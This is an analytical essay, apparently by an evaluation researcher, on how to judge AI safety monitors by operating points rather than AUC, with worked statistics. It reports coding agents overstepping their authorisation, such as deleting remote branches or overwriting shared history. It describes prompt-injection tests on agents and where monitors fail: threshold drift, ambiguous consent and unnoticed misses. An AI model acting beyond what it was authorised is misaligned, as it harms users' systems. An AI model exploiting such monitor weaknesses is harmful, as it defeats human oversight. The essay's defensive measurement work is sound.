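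*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends choosing the measure to fit the decision. If an operator can review a fixed number of cases, the measures should be precision and detection among that many top-scoring cases. When each case is decided separately at a known threshold, the paper recommends net benefit, which subtracts false alarms, weighted by their relative harm, from correct alarms. The AUC is appropriate when the operator will act on the top-scoring cases but does not yet know how many.

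MacDiarmid's three detection rates show how costs could settle the choice. In the million transcripts, going from a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to 1% catches 64 more unsafe transcripts and adds 8,999 false alarms, or about 140 for each extra catch. Going from 1% to 5% catches only 7 more and adds 39,996 false alarms, about 5,400 for each. Of the three settings, then, 1% is best if a miss is between 140 and 5,400 times as costly as a false alarm. Below that range 0.1% is better, and above it 5% is. (If a miss costs less than about 39 false alarms, it would be cheaper to raise no alarms at all.)

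So 1% would be a sensible setting for this probe across a wide range of weightings of misses against false alarms, but only at this base rate. If unsafe transcripts were ten times as common, both ends of that range would be about ten times lower. The objection is a good reason not to treat any one false-alarm rate as the standard, but it is also a reason to report several, because readers who weigh the two errors differently can each find the rate closest to the one they would choose. Rozenshteyn's argument about comparison also holds for an arbitrary rate, as long as everyone uses the same one.

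More seriously, the same false-alarm rate can mean different things depending on the safe examples used to measure it. Many of the harmless test prompts that Cunningham and colleagues used looked harmful, so they expected much higher false-alarm rates on these prompts than on ordinary traffic. A threshold that flags 1% of such prompts might flag 0.1% of ordinary traffic. Detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate are therefore comparable between two papers only if their safe examples were similar.

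## Four agent monitors with high AUC and weak alarms

MacDiarmid's detection rates for the sleeper-agent probe come from the ROC curve of the labelled test data, so they don't involve choosing a threshold in advance. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud Computing fixed every threshold on separate data before counting hits and false alarms on a test set.

Gao audited monitors in four settings. Two of them involve agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over several steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. In every setting, at least one monitor had an AUC above 0.87. Gao set thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, the highest false-alarm rates an operator would accept. No monitor passed the audit, which required staying within both budgets on the test set and catching at least 80% of positives at each.

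### What each monitor predicts

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Unit counted | Safe units for setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | whether a text is high-stakes | one input | 69 |
| Refusal | whether the model will refuse a request | one request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | whether the agent will carry out a planted instruction | one security case, attempted ten times | 100 |
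| ST-WebAgentBench | whether the agent will fail its task | one task template | 23 |

In each setting, Gao compared a text monitor, a probe on the model's activations, and a joint monitor that combines the two. The text monitor uses only what is visible when the alarm would be raised.

The high-stakes setting uses data from McKenzie and colleagues. The reported rates are consistent with their 604 medical test samples, half of them high-stakes. In the refusal setting, the monitor predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse, before the model generates any text. Both analyses are retrospective, because Gao had already seen earlier results on these benchmarks.

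The two agent settings are prospective, meaning Gao fixed the protocol before generating the test behaviour. One builds on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which provides simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts for testing agents. Each security case pairs a user task, such as summarising a day's appointments, with an injection task, which is an attacker's goal planted in data the agent will read. Gao ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each case. The monitor scores each attempt just after the agent reads the planted text, and an attempt is positive if the agent goes on to carry out the attacker's goal.

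The other agent setting uses *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether browser agents can complete business tasks without breaking rules, such as a requirement to ask before deleting a record. Gao used the benchmark's tasks in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and predicted task failure. Levy and colleagues found that agents broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed, so predicting whether an agent will fail a task is not the same as predicting whether it will do the task safely.

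### Alarms per step and alarms per task

A monitor that scores every step of an agent's work has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the operator stops or reviews a task after any alarm, the rate that matters is the share of safe tasks with at least one. When each of n independent steps has a false-alarm rate of p, that share is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A rate of 5% per step becomes 23% over five steps, 40% over ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% over twenty.

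Steps in the same task usually resemble each other, so independence is only a reference point. With a 5% false alarm rate per step and ten steps per task, the rate per task can range from 5%, if false alarms hit every step of the same few tasks, to 50%, if no task has more than one. Even a precise measurement of the rate per step therefore does not determine the rate per task.

The remedy is to give each safe task the score of its most suspicious step, and to set the threshold on those scores. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* for conversations and worked solutions to maths problems. They count a whole sequence as flagged if any step crosses the threshold.

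Gao goes further and groups several attempts at the same task into one case. In the AgentDojo setting, a case produces a false alarm if any of its safe attempts raises an alarm, and a hit if any of its unsafe attempts does. Of the 82 test cases with usable scores, 75 have a safe attempt and 38 have an unsafe one. The 31 cases with both are included when measuring both false alarms and hits.

This way of counting suits a system that retries its tasks. It does not estimate what would happen if the agent tried each task once, or if the operator stopped all attempts after the first alarm. When Gao recalculated the results separately for each of the ten attempts, the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%. Some of that spread comes from small samples, since one of the ten attempts had only 14 positive cases.

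### How many safe examples a threshold needs

A threshold that meets a 5% false-alarm budget on a sample of safe examples can exceed it on new ones, because the highest safe scores in the sample can be low by luck, as in the example of ten requests. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested the obvious method of choosing the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of the safe examples in a sample. They used 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 examples, and only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%.

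To be confident of staying within budget, the operator needs a margin. The most cautious threshold that the data can supply is the highest score among m independent safe examples, with an alarm only for scores above it. Let α be the budget, and let c be the score that a share α of all safe examples would exceed. The true false-alarm rate is above α only if the threshold lies below c, which requires all m scores to fall below c. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so

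P(true false-alarm rate > α) = (1 − α)ᵐ

Suppose the operator accepts a probability of at most δ that the threshold breaks the budget. Taking logarithms of (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| False-alarm budget | Smallest number of independent safe examples |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
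| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 95% confidence, the number of safe examples needed is roughly three divided by the budget, so sixty are just enough for a 5% budget. (Tong and colleagues print 45 for a 10% budget at 95% confidence, but they swapped two examples, and 45 is the number for a 5% budget at 90% confidence.)

These minimums concern only the false-alarm rate. With exactly 59 safe examples, the threshold has to be the highest safe score, and one unusual example can push it above most of the unsafe scores. More data allows a lower threshold. A threshold at the r-th highest safe score exceeds the false-alarm budget only if fewer than r of the m safe scores exceed c, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. For the 100 safe cases in the AgentDojo setting, Gao could use the second-highest score for the 5% budget and the fifth-highest for 10%. Flagging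 5% or 10% of those cases would put the threshold at the sixth-highest or eleventh-highest score, respectively.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer safe examples. Schirmer and colleagues compare the stricter kind of threshold with a less cautious one, which keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over all the sets of safe examples the operator might have drawn. If the threshold is the highest of m safe scores, new safe examples exceed it at an average rate of 1/(m + 1), so 19 safe examples are enough for a 5% budget and 9 for 10%. In Schirmer and colleagues' maths tests, the less cautious threshold also caught more wrong answers.

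*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the average guarantee for a monitor that warns when an agent's run is heading for failure. The monitor caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark, with thresholds fixed on separate runs for a 10% budget. Two simpler monitors caught 81% to 100% on three of the four benchmarks, but a detection rate for whole runs does not show that their alarms came just before the runs ended, when little of the run could still be saved.

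### Results at thresholds fixed in advance

| Setting | Monitor | AUC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detection, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusal | joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | probe on last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
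| AgentDojo | joint | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo | probe on average of tokens | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | probe | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

These monitors all fell short, but for different reasons that need different fixes. An operator might have too few safe examples to set a threshold. The scores of safe and unsafe examples might overlap so much that no threshold within the budget catches enough unsafe examples. Or a well-supported threshold might stop working when the data change.

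### Too few safe examples

In the ST-WebAgentBench setting, Gao had 23 safe task templates for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 that a 10% budget requires. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores, the probability of exceeding the budget would have been 0.9²³, or about 9%, for a 10% budget and 31% for a 5% budget. Both probabilities are above the 5% that Gao allowed, so the procedure abstained by setting the threshold to infinity.

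A monitor with an infinite threshold never raises an alarm, so it catches nothing and has a false-alarm rate of zero on any test set. Reporting that zero against a 5% false-alarm budget would be misleading, because a monitor that was switched off would have the same rate. Gao therefore left the rates blank and reported the abstention.

Scoring more actions would not have solved the problem. The test set had 2,237 scored browser actions, but only 28 safe templates. Actions in the same template tend to share pages, wording and difficulties, so scoring hundreds of them may reveal little about how the monitor would score a new task.

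Whether to abstain depends on how much confidence the operator wants. A threshold set at the highest of the 23 scores would have met even the 5% budget under the average guarantee, since 1/24 is 4.2%. An operator who can watch the alarm rate and adjust the threshold later might reasonably accept that. But that threshold has a 31% chance of exceeding the budget, which is a good reason to collect another 36 templates if the operator has to get it right the first time.

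### Overlapping scores

The refusal setting had 372 safe requests for choosing the threshold, more than enough for both budgets. False alarms on the test set stayed within the 5% and 10% budgets, at 2.4% and 9.1%. The joint monitor still missed 28% of refusals at the 5% budget and 22% at the 10% budget.

Gao also tried thresholds without a safety margin, to check whether the margin was keeping detection low. At the 5% budget, this raised the probe's detection rate only from 71.9% to 74.8%. The remaining refusals evidently score no higher than the most suspicious of the other requests, and more data for setting the threshold cannot separate them. At the 10% budget, the margin mattered more. Without it, detection reached 81.3%, above the 80% requirement, but false alarms rose to 11.4%.

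The published data for this setting also had a leak, with 207 of the 969 test requests appearing in the training set. On the other 762, the joint monitor caught 70.7% of refusals at the 5% budget and 77.4% at the 10% budget, slightly less than on the full set, so the leak does not explain the result.

For the high-stakes inputs, Gao also attributes the missed detections to overlap, but a shortage of data probably contributed. With only 69 safe examples, the threshold for the 5% budget had to be the highest safe score. On average, only 1.4% of new safe inputs would exceed that score. The joint monitor raised false alarms on 0.7% of safe test inputs, so it left most of its budget unused. More safe examples for setting the threshold would have allowed a lower threshold and more detections, but these figures are not enough to tell whether detection would have reached 80%.

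The AUCs in this setting also understated the difference between monitors. The text monitor had an AUC of 0.940 and the joint monitor 0.957, a gap many readers would ignore. At the thresholds for the 5% budget, the text monitor caught 37.7% of high-stakes inputs and the joint monitor caught 64.2%.

Gao chose the 80% requirement, and the audit does not present it as a standard for every use. A monitor that catches 64% of high-stakes inputs and flags fewer than 1% of the others could be a useful first filter before a check that takes more resources.

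### A threshold that does not carry over

In the AgentDojo setting, Gao had 100 safe cases, enough to set thresholds for both budgets. But at the 10% budget, the last-token probe flagged 14 of the 75 safe test cases, or 18.7%. The text monitor and the joint monitor each flagged 15, or 20%.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 safe scores, so about 5% of new safe cases should exceed it, or about four of the 75. If the threshold-setting cases and the test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more exceeding it would have been about 0.17%, after accounting for random variation in the threshold. The two sets contained different user tasks, which may be enough to explain the difference, but the audit does not establish the cause.

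At the 5% budget, the probe on the last token and the text monitor each caught two of the 38 positive cases, and the joint monitor caught one. A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had the best AUC in this setting at 0.922, but it caught none at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget.

A monitor with an AUC of 0.922 can still catch nothing. By the lower limit on detection derived for the sleeper-agent probes, an AUC must be above 0.95 to guarantee any detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. The AUC also compares individual attempts, whereas the threshold depends on the highest score among all the safe attempts in each case. With 100 safe cases and the threshold at the second-highest of these scores, two cases with unusually high scores are enough to put the threshold above every unsafe attempt.

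The alarms were also unevenly spread across the four simulated environments. At the 5% budget, every correct alarm came from the Slack tasks. Both of the text monitor's false alarms also came from Slack, giving it a false-alarm rate of 14.3% there and 2.7% overall. A monitor can therefore stay within its false-alarm budget on average and still have a much higher false-alarm rate for one group of users.

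Gao had required at least 40 positive test cases but got 38, so the audit labels this test as having insufficient support. Gao did not add cases afterwards to reach the minimum. The shortfall makes the detection rates less certain but does not affect the excess of false alarms, which came from the 75 safe cases.

Other researchers have found larger failures of the same kind. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes an agent monitor based on text similarity. Its threshold flagged none of 192 safe replies in the data used to set it. If those replies were independent and typical of later ones, the true false-alarm rate should have been below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. On new safe requests, the threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from another (35.9%). Both the request templates and the source formats had changed, so the researchers could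 not say which change was responsible.

The higher threshold also reduced detections from 11 of 19 to one for the model with 15 false alarms. The operator would have lost most of the monitor's usefulness, and the false-alarm rate would not have stayed low.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) points to a common reason for such failures in jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Researchers often set thresholds on curated sets of harmless instructions, which can differ a lot from what people type into a chatbot. The false-alarm rate in use may therefore be far from the intended one.

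A threshold can fail when the monitored model changes, even if the data stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a probe threshold set for 5% false alarms. The false-alarm rate drifted after model updates, even though the updates preserved the probe's ranking of examples. Resetting the threshold on harmless inputs restored the intended rate only when those inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold.

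When a threshold stops working for this reason, the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate again on safe examples from the new tasks, the new users or the updated model. More examples of the old kind would only make the estimate for the old data more precise.

### A lower AUC with better detection

Developers often choose between versions of a monitor by AUC, and Gao found a case where doing so would have led them to choose the worse alarm. In the refusal setting, Gao retrained the probe to maximise the partial AUC for false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%, so the rest of the curve did not affect training.

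| Training objective | AUC | Detection, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Partial AUC, 0 to 10% | 0.918 | 81.1% | 6.7% |

The retrained probe caught more refusals and raised fewer false alarms, yet its AUC was lower. The new objective rewarded it only for ranking refusals above the most suspicious of the other requests. Ranking the rest less well would lower the AUC without affecting the alarms.

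The result is exploratory because Gao had already looked at the test data before trying the new objective. A version for the 5% budget, which Gao specified separately in advance, lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4% instead of raising it. The example is good evidence that AUC and detection can move in opposite directions, but it does little to show that training on partial AUC makes better monitors.

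### Three levels of claim

A high AUC still supports some claims about a probe. Gao separates three levels, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

| Level | Evidence required | Settings that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation accessibility | A probe fixed in advance ranks held-out examples well | All four |
| Restricted predictive value | Adding activations clearly improves on a monitor that sees the same text | High-stakes inputs, refusal |
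| Alarm-policy validity | A threshold fixed on separate data meets the false-alarm budget and catches enough, with enough positive cases to tell | None |

The comparison with a text monitor matters because a model computes its activations from the text it reads. If Y is the outcome, A the activations and O everything visible to the monitor, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

This means that the activations add no information about the outcome beyond what the text contains, so an ideal text monitor could in principle do at least as well as any probe. Real text monitors are limited, and a probe may still find the relevant information more easily or with fewer labelled examples. An improvement shows only that the probe beats one particular text monitor, which is why Gao calls its predictive value "restricted".

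How much activations improve detection depends on the text monitor they are added to. For the high-stakes inputs, where the text monitor used only word patterns, adding activations raised detection at the 5% false-alarm budget by 26.5 percentage points (95% interval 15.3 to 42.7). In the refusal setting, where the text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, the improvement was 10.6 points (95% interval 7.5 to 13.9). A stronger text monitor might have reduced the first figure considerably, given that McKenzie and colleagues' best language-model monitor caught more than their best probe at a 1% false-alarm rate.

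The agent settings did not get past the first level. On AgentDojo, the joint monitor caught one fewer case than the text monitor at the 5% budget, and the two monitors made identical decisions on the positive cases at the 10% budget. On ST-WebAgentBench, adding activations raised the AUC by 0.02, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.06.

The two retrospective settings could not reach the top level, whatever their detection rates, because nobody had specified in advance how many positive test cases they needed. Even a monitor that reached it might not be worth using. Gao did not measure the burden of reviews or wrongly blocked tasks, or whether acting on the alarms would prevent harm, and treats the benefit of intervening as a separate question.

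The audit also has a single author. Both prospective tests used the same 7-billion-parameter model, with one kind of attack on AgentDojo and one web application on ST-WebAgentBench. Other researchers can recompute the reported figures from the saved scores, but they would need to run a new experiment to reproduce the agents' behaviour or retrain the probes.

Gao points out that activation monitors substantially improved detection in two of the four settings, and explicitly does not argue that they fail in general. The settings were not a random sample of the tasks such monitors might perform, so we cannot estimate how often monitors fail in use from the fact that none of the four reached the top level.

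## Claude Code's auto mode: error rates from 52 real examples

Gao's audit reported each monitor's AUC as well as its alarms. Anthropic has published error rates, but no AUC or ROC curve, for the monitor in its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code runs commands and changes files on the user's computer, and until August 2026 it asked for approval first by default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time many stopped paying close attention to them.

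Auto mode gives the decision to a classifier instead. Anthropic launched it as a preview on 24 March, alongside *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The classifier mainly targets "overeager" actions, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work on shared code).

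### Two stages, two operating points

The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. In the first stage it answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers yes, a second stage repeats the prompt with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before giving a verdict. Auto mode blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

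| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The two rows are two operating points of one system. The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so adding it is like raising a threshold. On the real tool calls, the second stage removes about 810 of 850 false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

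Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on the base rate, which Anthropic does not report. If one call in a thousand is overeager, then in a million calls the first stage alone would catch 934 of the 1,000 overeager actions and raise about 85,000 false alarms. Both stages together would catch 830 and raise about 4,000. Adding the second stage would therefore raise precision from 1% to 17%, and the first stage alone would be better only if a miss were at least 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

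That ratio is defensible for an agent that might delete a production database, because most false alarms cause little disruption. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. But auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. With the first stage alone, an agent doing only harmless work would reach the limit of twenty after about 235 calls on average, compared with 5,000 with both stages.

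### Labels and whole counts

Readers can check a percentage from a small test against the number of examples, because the number of errors must be whole. For the 52 overeager actions, 17% can only be nine misses, since eight would be 15% and ten would be 19%. The first stage's 6.6% falls between three misses (5.8%) and four (7.7%), so it doesn't match any whole number. It might be an average over repeated runs or come from a slightly different set of examples, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

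Rates on the larger sets are easier to match to counts. The synthetic miss rate of 5.7% is 57 of 1,000, and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% is about 40 of 10,000 (between 35 and 45, because the rate is rounded).

The labels behind the 40 false alarms are less clear. The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees' real work, but Anthropic does not say whether or how anyone checked that they were benign. If nobody did, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct. For example, if ten of the calls were overeager actions, auto mode would have caught about eight of them, and the actual false-alarm rate would be 0.32%.

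Labelling far fewer than 10,000 calls could settle this. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) checks a classifier that sorts the security rules people write for Claude Code. Two annotators labelled 180 items, 60 from each of the classifier's three categories, without seeing each other's labels or the classifier's. Weighting the results by category size gave a precision of 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.96. For auto mode, labelling all 40 blocked calls would show how many were false alarms.

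### Intervals for a proportion

The nine misses in 52 examples give an estimate of the miss rate on all the overeager actions that Anthropic might have collected in the same way. A confidence interval gives a range for that rate. If researchers repeated the test many times with new examples and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula most people learn is the normal approximation. With an observed rate p̂ on n examples, it is

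p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The square root estimates the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. Because this estimate is calculated from p̂, a sample that happens to contain few errors gives both a low rate and a small standard error, so the interval is too narrow when the observed rate is too low. If the sample contains no errors, the interval's width is zero.

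The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each possible true rate p separately. It includes every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two limits:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

| Test | Errors | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real calls | 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
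| Misses on real overeager actions | 9 of 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Misses on synthetic data leaks | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

Auto mode might miss anywhere from one in eleven overeager actions to nearly one in three. The normal approximation gives 7% to 28%, which is lower at both ends and makes auto mode look better.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions and counted how many intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The Wilson interval performed well throughout, as did a Bayesian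 interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. For nine misses in 52, the Bayesian interval is also about 9% to 30%. Both intervals can be computed in a line or two of code.

The normal approximation can fail much worse for a safety monitor, because the monitor's false-alarm rate should be close to zero. Suppose the true rate is 0.4% and the test has 200 safe examples. In 45% of such tests, the monitor would raise no false alarms, and the approximation would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

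Anthropic adjusted the first stage to catch more of the same overeager actions on which it reports the 6.6%. It also compared versions of the classifier's input on this set and kept the one that reads only user messages and actions. The 17% may therefore be somewhat optimistic. No interval formula accounts for tuning on the test set, so the range of 9% to 30% covers only the chance variation in which 52 actions ended up in the set.

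### When a test finds no errors

Zero errors in n independent examples is compatible with any true error rate low enough to make such a clean result reasonably likely. The usual upper limit is the rate p at which it would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The same calculation set the minimum number of safe examples for a threshold in Gao's audit. If auto mode had caught all 52 overeager actions, its true miss rate could still have been nearly 6%.

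*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result in full. A rule-based classifier for faults in AI agents' work flagged none of the 21 cases that a human annotator considered clean. The paper gives the false-alarm rate an upper limit of about 13%, close to the 14% from the rule of three, and also reports that the classifier caught only three of the six faulty cases.

The rule holds only for independent examples. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks used instructions planted in content the agent would read, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models. If all 720 were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at each attack always had the same outcome,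 there would be only 72 independent examples and the limit would be about 4%.

Even the lower limit would be little evidence of how well auto mode works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when auto mode was off, or about two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

### Real and synthetic positives

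The intervals for the real overeager actions and the synthetic data leaks do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 17% and 5.7%. But the two sets differ in the kind of action as well as in origin. The synthetic examples were attempts to send sensitive data out, for instance in a web request or a push to an untrusted server, whereas the real ones were many kinds of mistakes by an agent trying to help. Sending credentials to an unknown address is suspicious in almost any session, but a user may well have asked the agent to delete a branch.

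Anthropic reports the two sets separately and calls the 17% miss rate on the real examples "the honest number". Pooling the sets would give 66 misses in 1,052, or 6.3%, with a narrower interval of 5% to 8%. Almost all of that precision would come from the synthetic leaks, so the pooled rate would describe overeager actions badly.

Synthetic positives are more useful for finding faults. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which changed the classifier in response. The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic. It does not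 give the number of attacks, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval.

The 52 real positives also have a selection problem, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They therefore include only overeager actions that somebody noticed. Unnoticed ones may well be harder for a classifier to detect too, in which case the true miss rate would be higher than the measured one.

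Anthropic says the set is small because, for each example, the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. About 220 examples would narrow the interval to five percentage points either side of 17%. That is a lot of dangerous attempts to wait for, but a company with this much coding traffic could probably collect them.

### An independent test on ambiguous tasks

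In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (April 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope. They wrote 128 prompts about four routine tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. In one prompt, the user says that a stale job for a certain ticket "could use attention". The environment also contains similarly named jobs that belong to other people, and a fixed rule determines which jobs the user has authorised the agent to touch.

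The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81%. It blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%.

Several actions can come from the same prompt, so they are not independent. Ji and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals with a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, which gave 74% to 87% for the miss rate. A Wilson interval, which ignores the grouping, is almost the same. Grouping may matter more for the false alarms, because 13 of the 22 came from restarting services. The agent retried blocked commands there one at a time, so a single mistaken judgement could count several times.

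A language model labelled each action by comparing it with the list of authorised targets. A human annotator checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44. When the researchers reversed the six disputed labels, the miss rate fell only from 81% to 79.6%. But if the annotator would have disputed the same share (12%) of all 253 labels, about 30 are in doubt, and the researchers tested the effect of reversing only six. Even so, no plausible number of wrong labels would lower the miss rate to 17%.

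Sampling error cannot explain the difference between these two figures either, because their intervals, 9% to 30% and 74% to 87%, are far apart. The two tests measure the miss rate on different populations of unsafe actions, so more examples would make each estimate more precise without bringing the two closer together. Ji and colleagues likewise call the result a stress test and say it does not reveal a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

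Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses suggests why ambiguous requests are so much harder. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. The independent benchmark consists almost entirely of decisions like this.

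The miss rate in service depends on how common such cases are. If a share w of unsafe actions resembles the benchmark and the rest resembles Anthropic's set, then

miss rate = 0.81w + 0.17(1 − w)

If w is 20%, auto mode would miss about 30% of unsafe actions. Nobody has published an estimate of w, and it must vary between users. Someone who only edits a personal website will rarely face the problem the benchmark tests, but an engineer who manages shared servers may face it every day.

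The false-alarm rate was also higher for high-impact targets. Auto mode blocked 6 of 65 safe actions on low-impact targets (9%) and 16 of 46 on high-impact ones (35%). Both rates are far above the 0.4% on ordinary traffic.

Auto mode blocked 19% of unsafe actions and 20% of safe ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was unsafe. The operating point is on the diagonal of the ROC plot, as it would be if auto mode blocked actions at random. Auto mode does not send every action to the classifier, but the result is similar for the 160 actions that went to the classifier, which blocked 27 of 91 unsafe ones and 22 of 69 safe ones. Auto mode did better on some tasks, such as cancelling jobs, where it blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions and 6 of 57 safe ones.

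### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026 and published a comparison with human reviewers. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. These counts imply that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110. Testers also became less careful over a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests.

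With these numbers, the choice of interval method hardly matters. The Wilson intervals are 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for auto mode. But Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If the 1,053 sessions shared a few dozen commands, the interval for auto mode should be wider, for the same reason as with the repeated attacks.

Auto mode's miss rate here is 11%, lower than its 17% on real overeager actions. The classifier had probably improved, and these commands were probably easier, but the lower rate doesn't establish either, because 11% is within the 9% to 30% interval for the earlier rate.

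The study also gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode or the testers. A monitor that blocked every command would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Operation, Different Permission* that this is a practical problem. Their benchmark presents the same operation with and without valid permission, and they found that many blocks were the result of failed reviews, for instance because of badly formatted output, rather than correct refusals. They recommend counting both the unauthorised actions a monitor stops and the authorised ones it lets through.

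The 0.4% from March only partly fills this gap, because Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Reports from customers don't fill it either. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone would produce the same figure if their rate were 0.4% per call and a typical session had 26 independent calls.

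The comparison still supports the claim that tired or inattentive reviewers approve most of the clearly dangerous commands they see, while auto mode stops most such commands. It is weaker evidence about careful engineers working on their own systems, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### What a curve would have added

Auto mode's two operating points are more useful than its AUC to someone deciding whether to turn it on. They show that the version users are running misses about a sixth of overeager actions, and that a more cautious version would interrupt them twenty times as often. Joining the two points to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.96, which looks excellent but doesn't show either of these facts.

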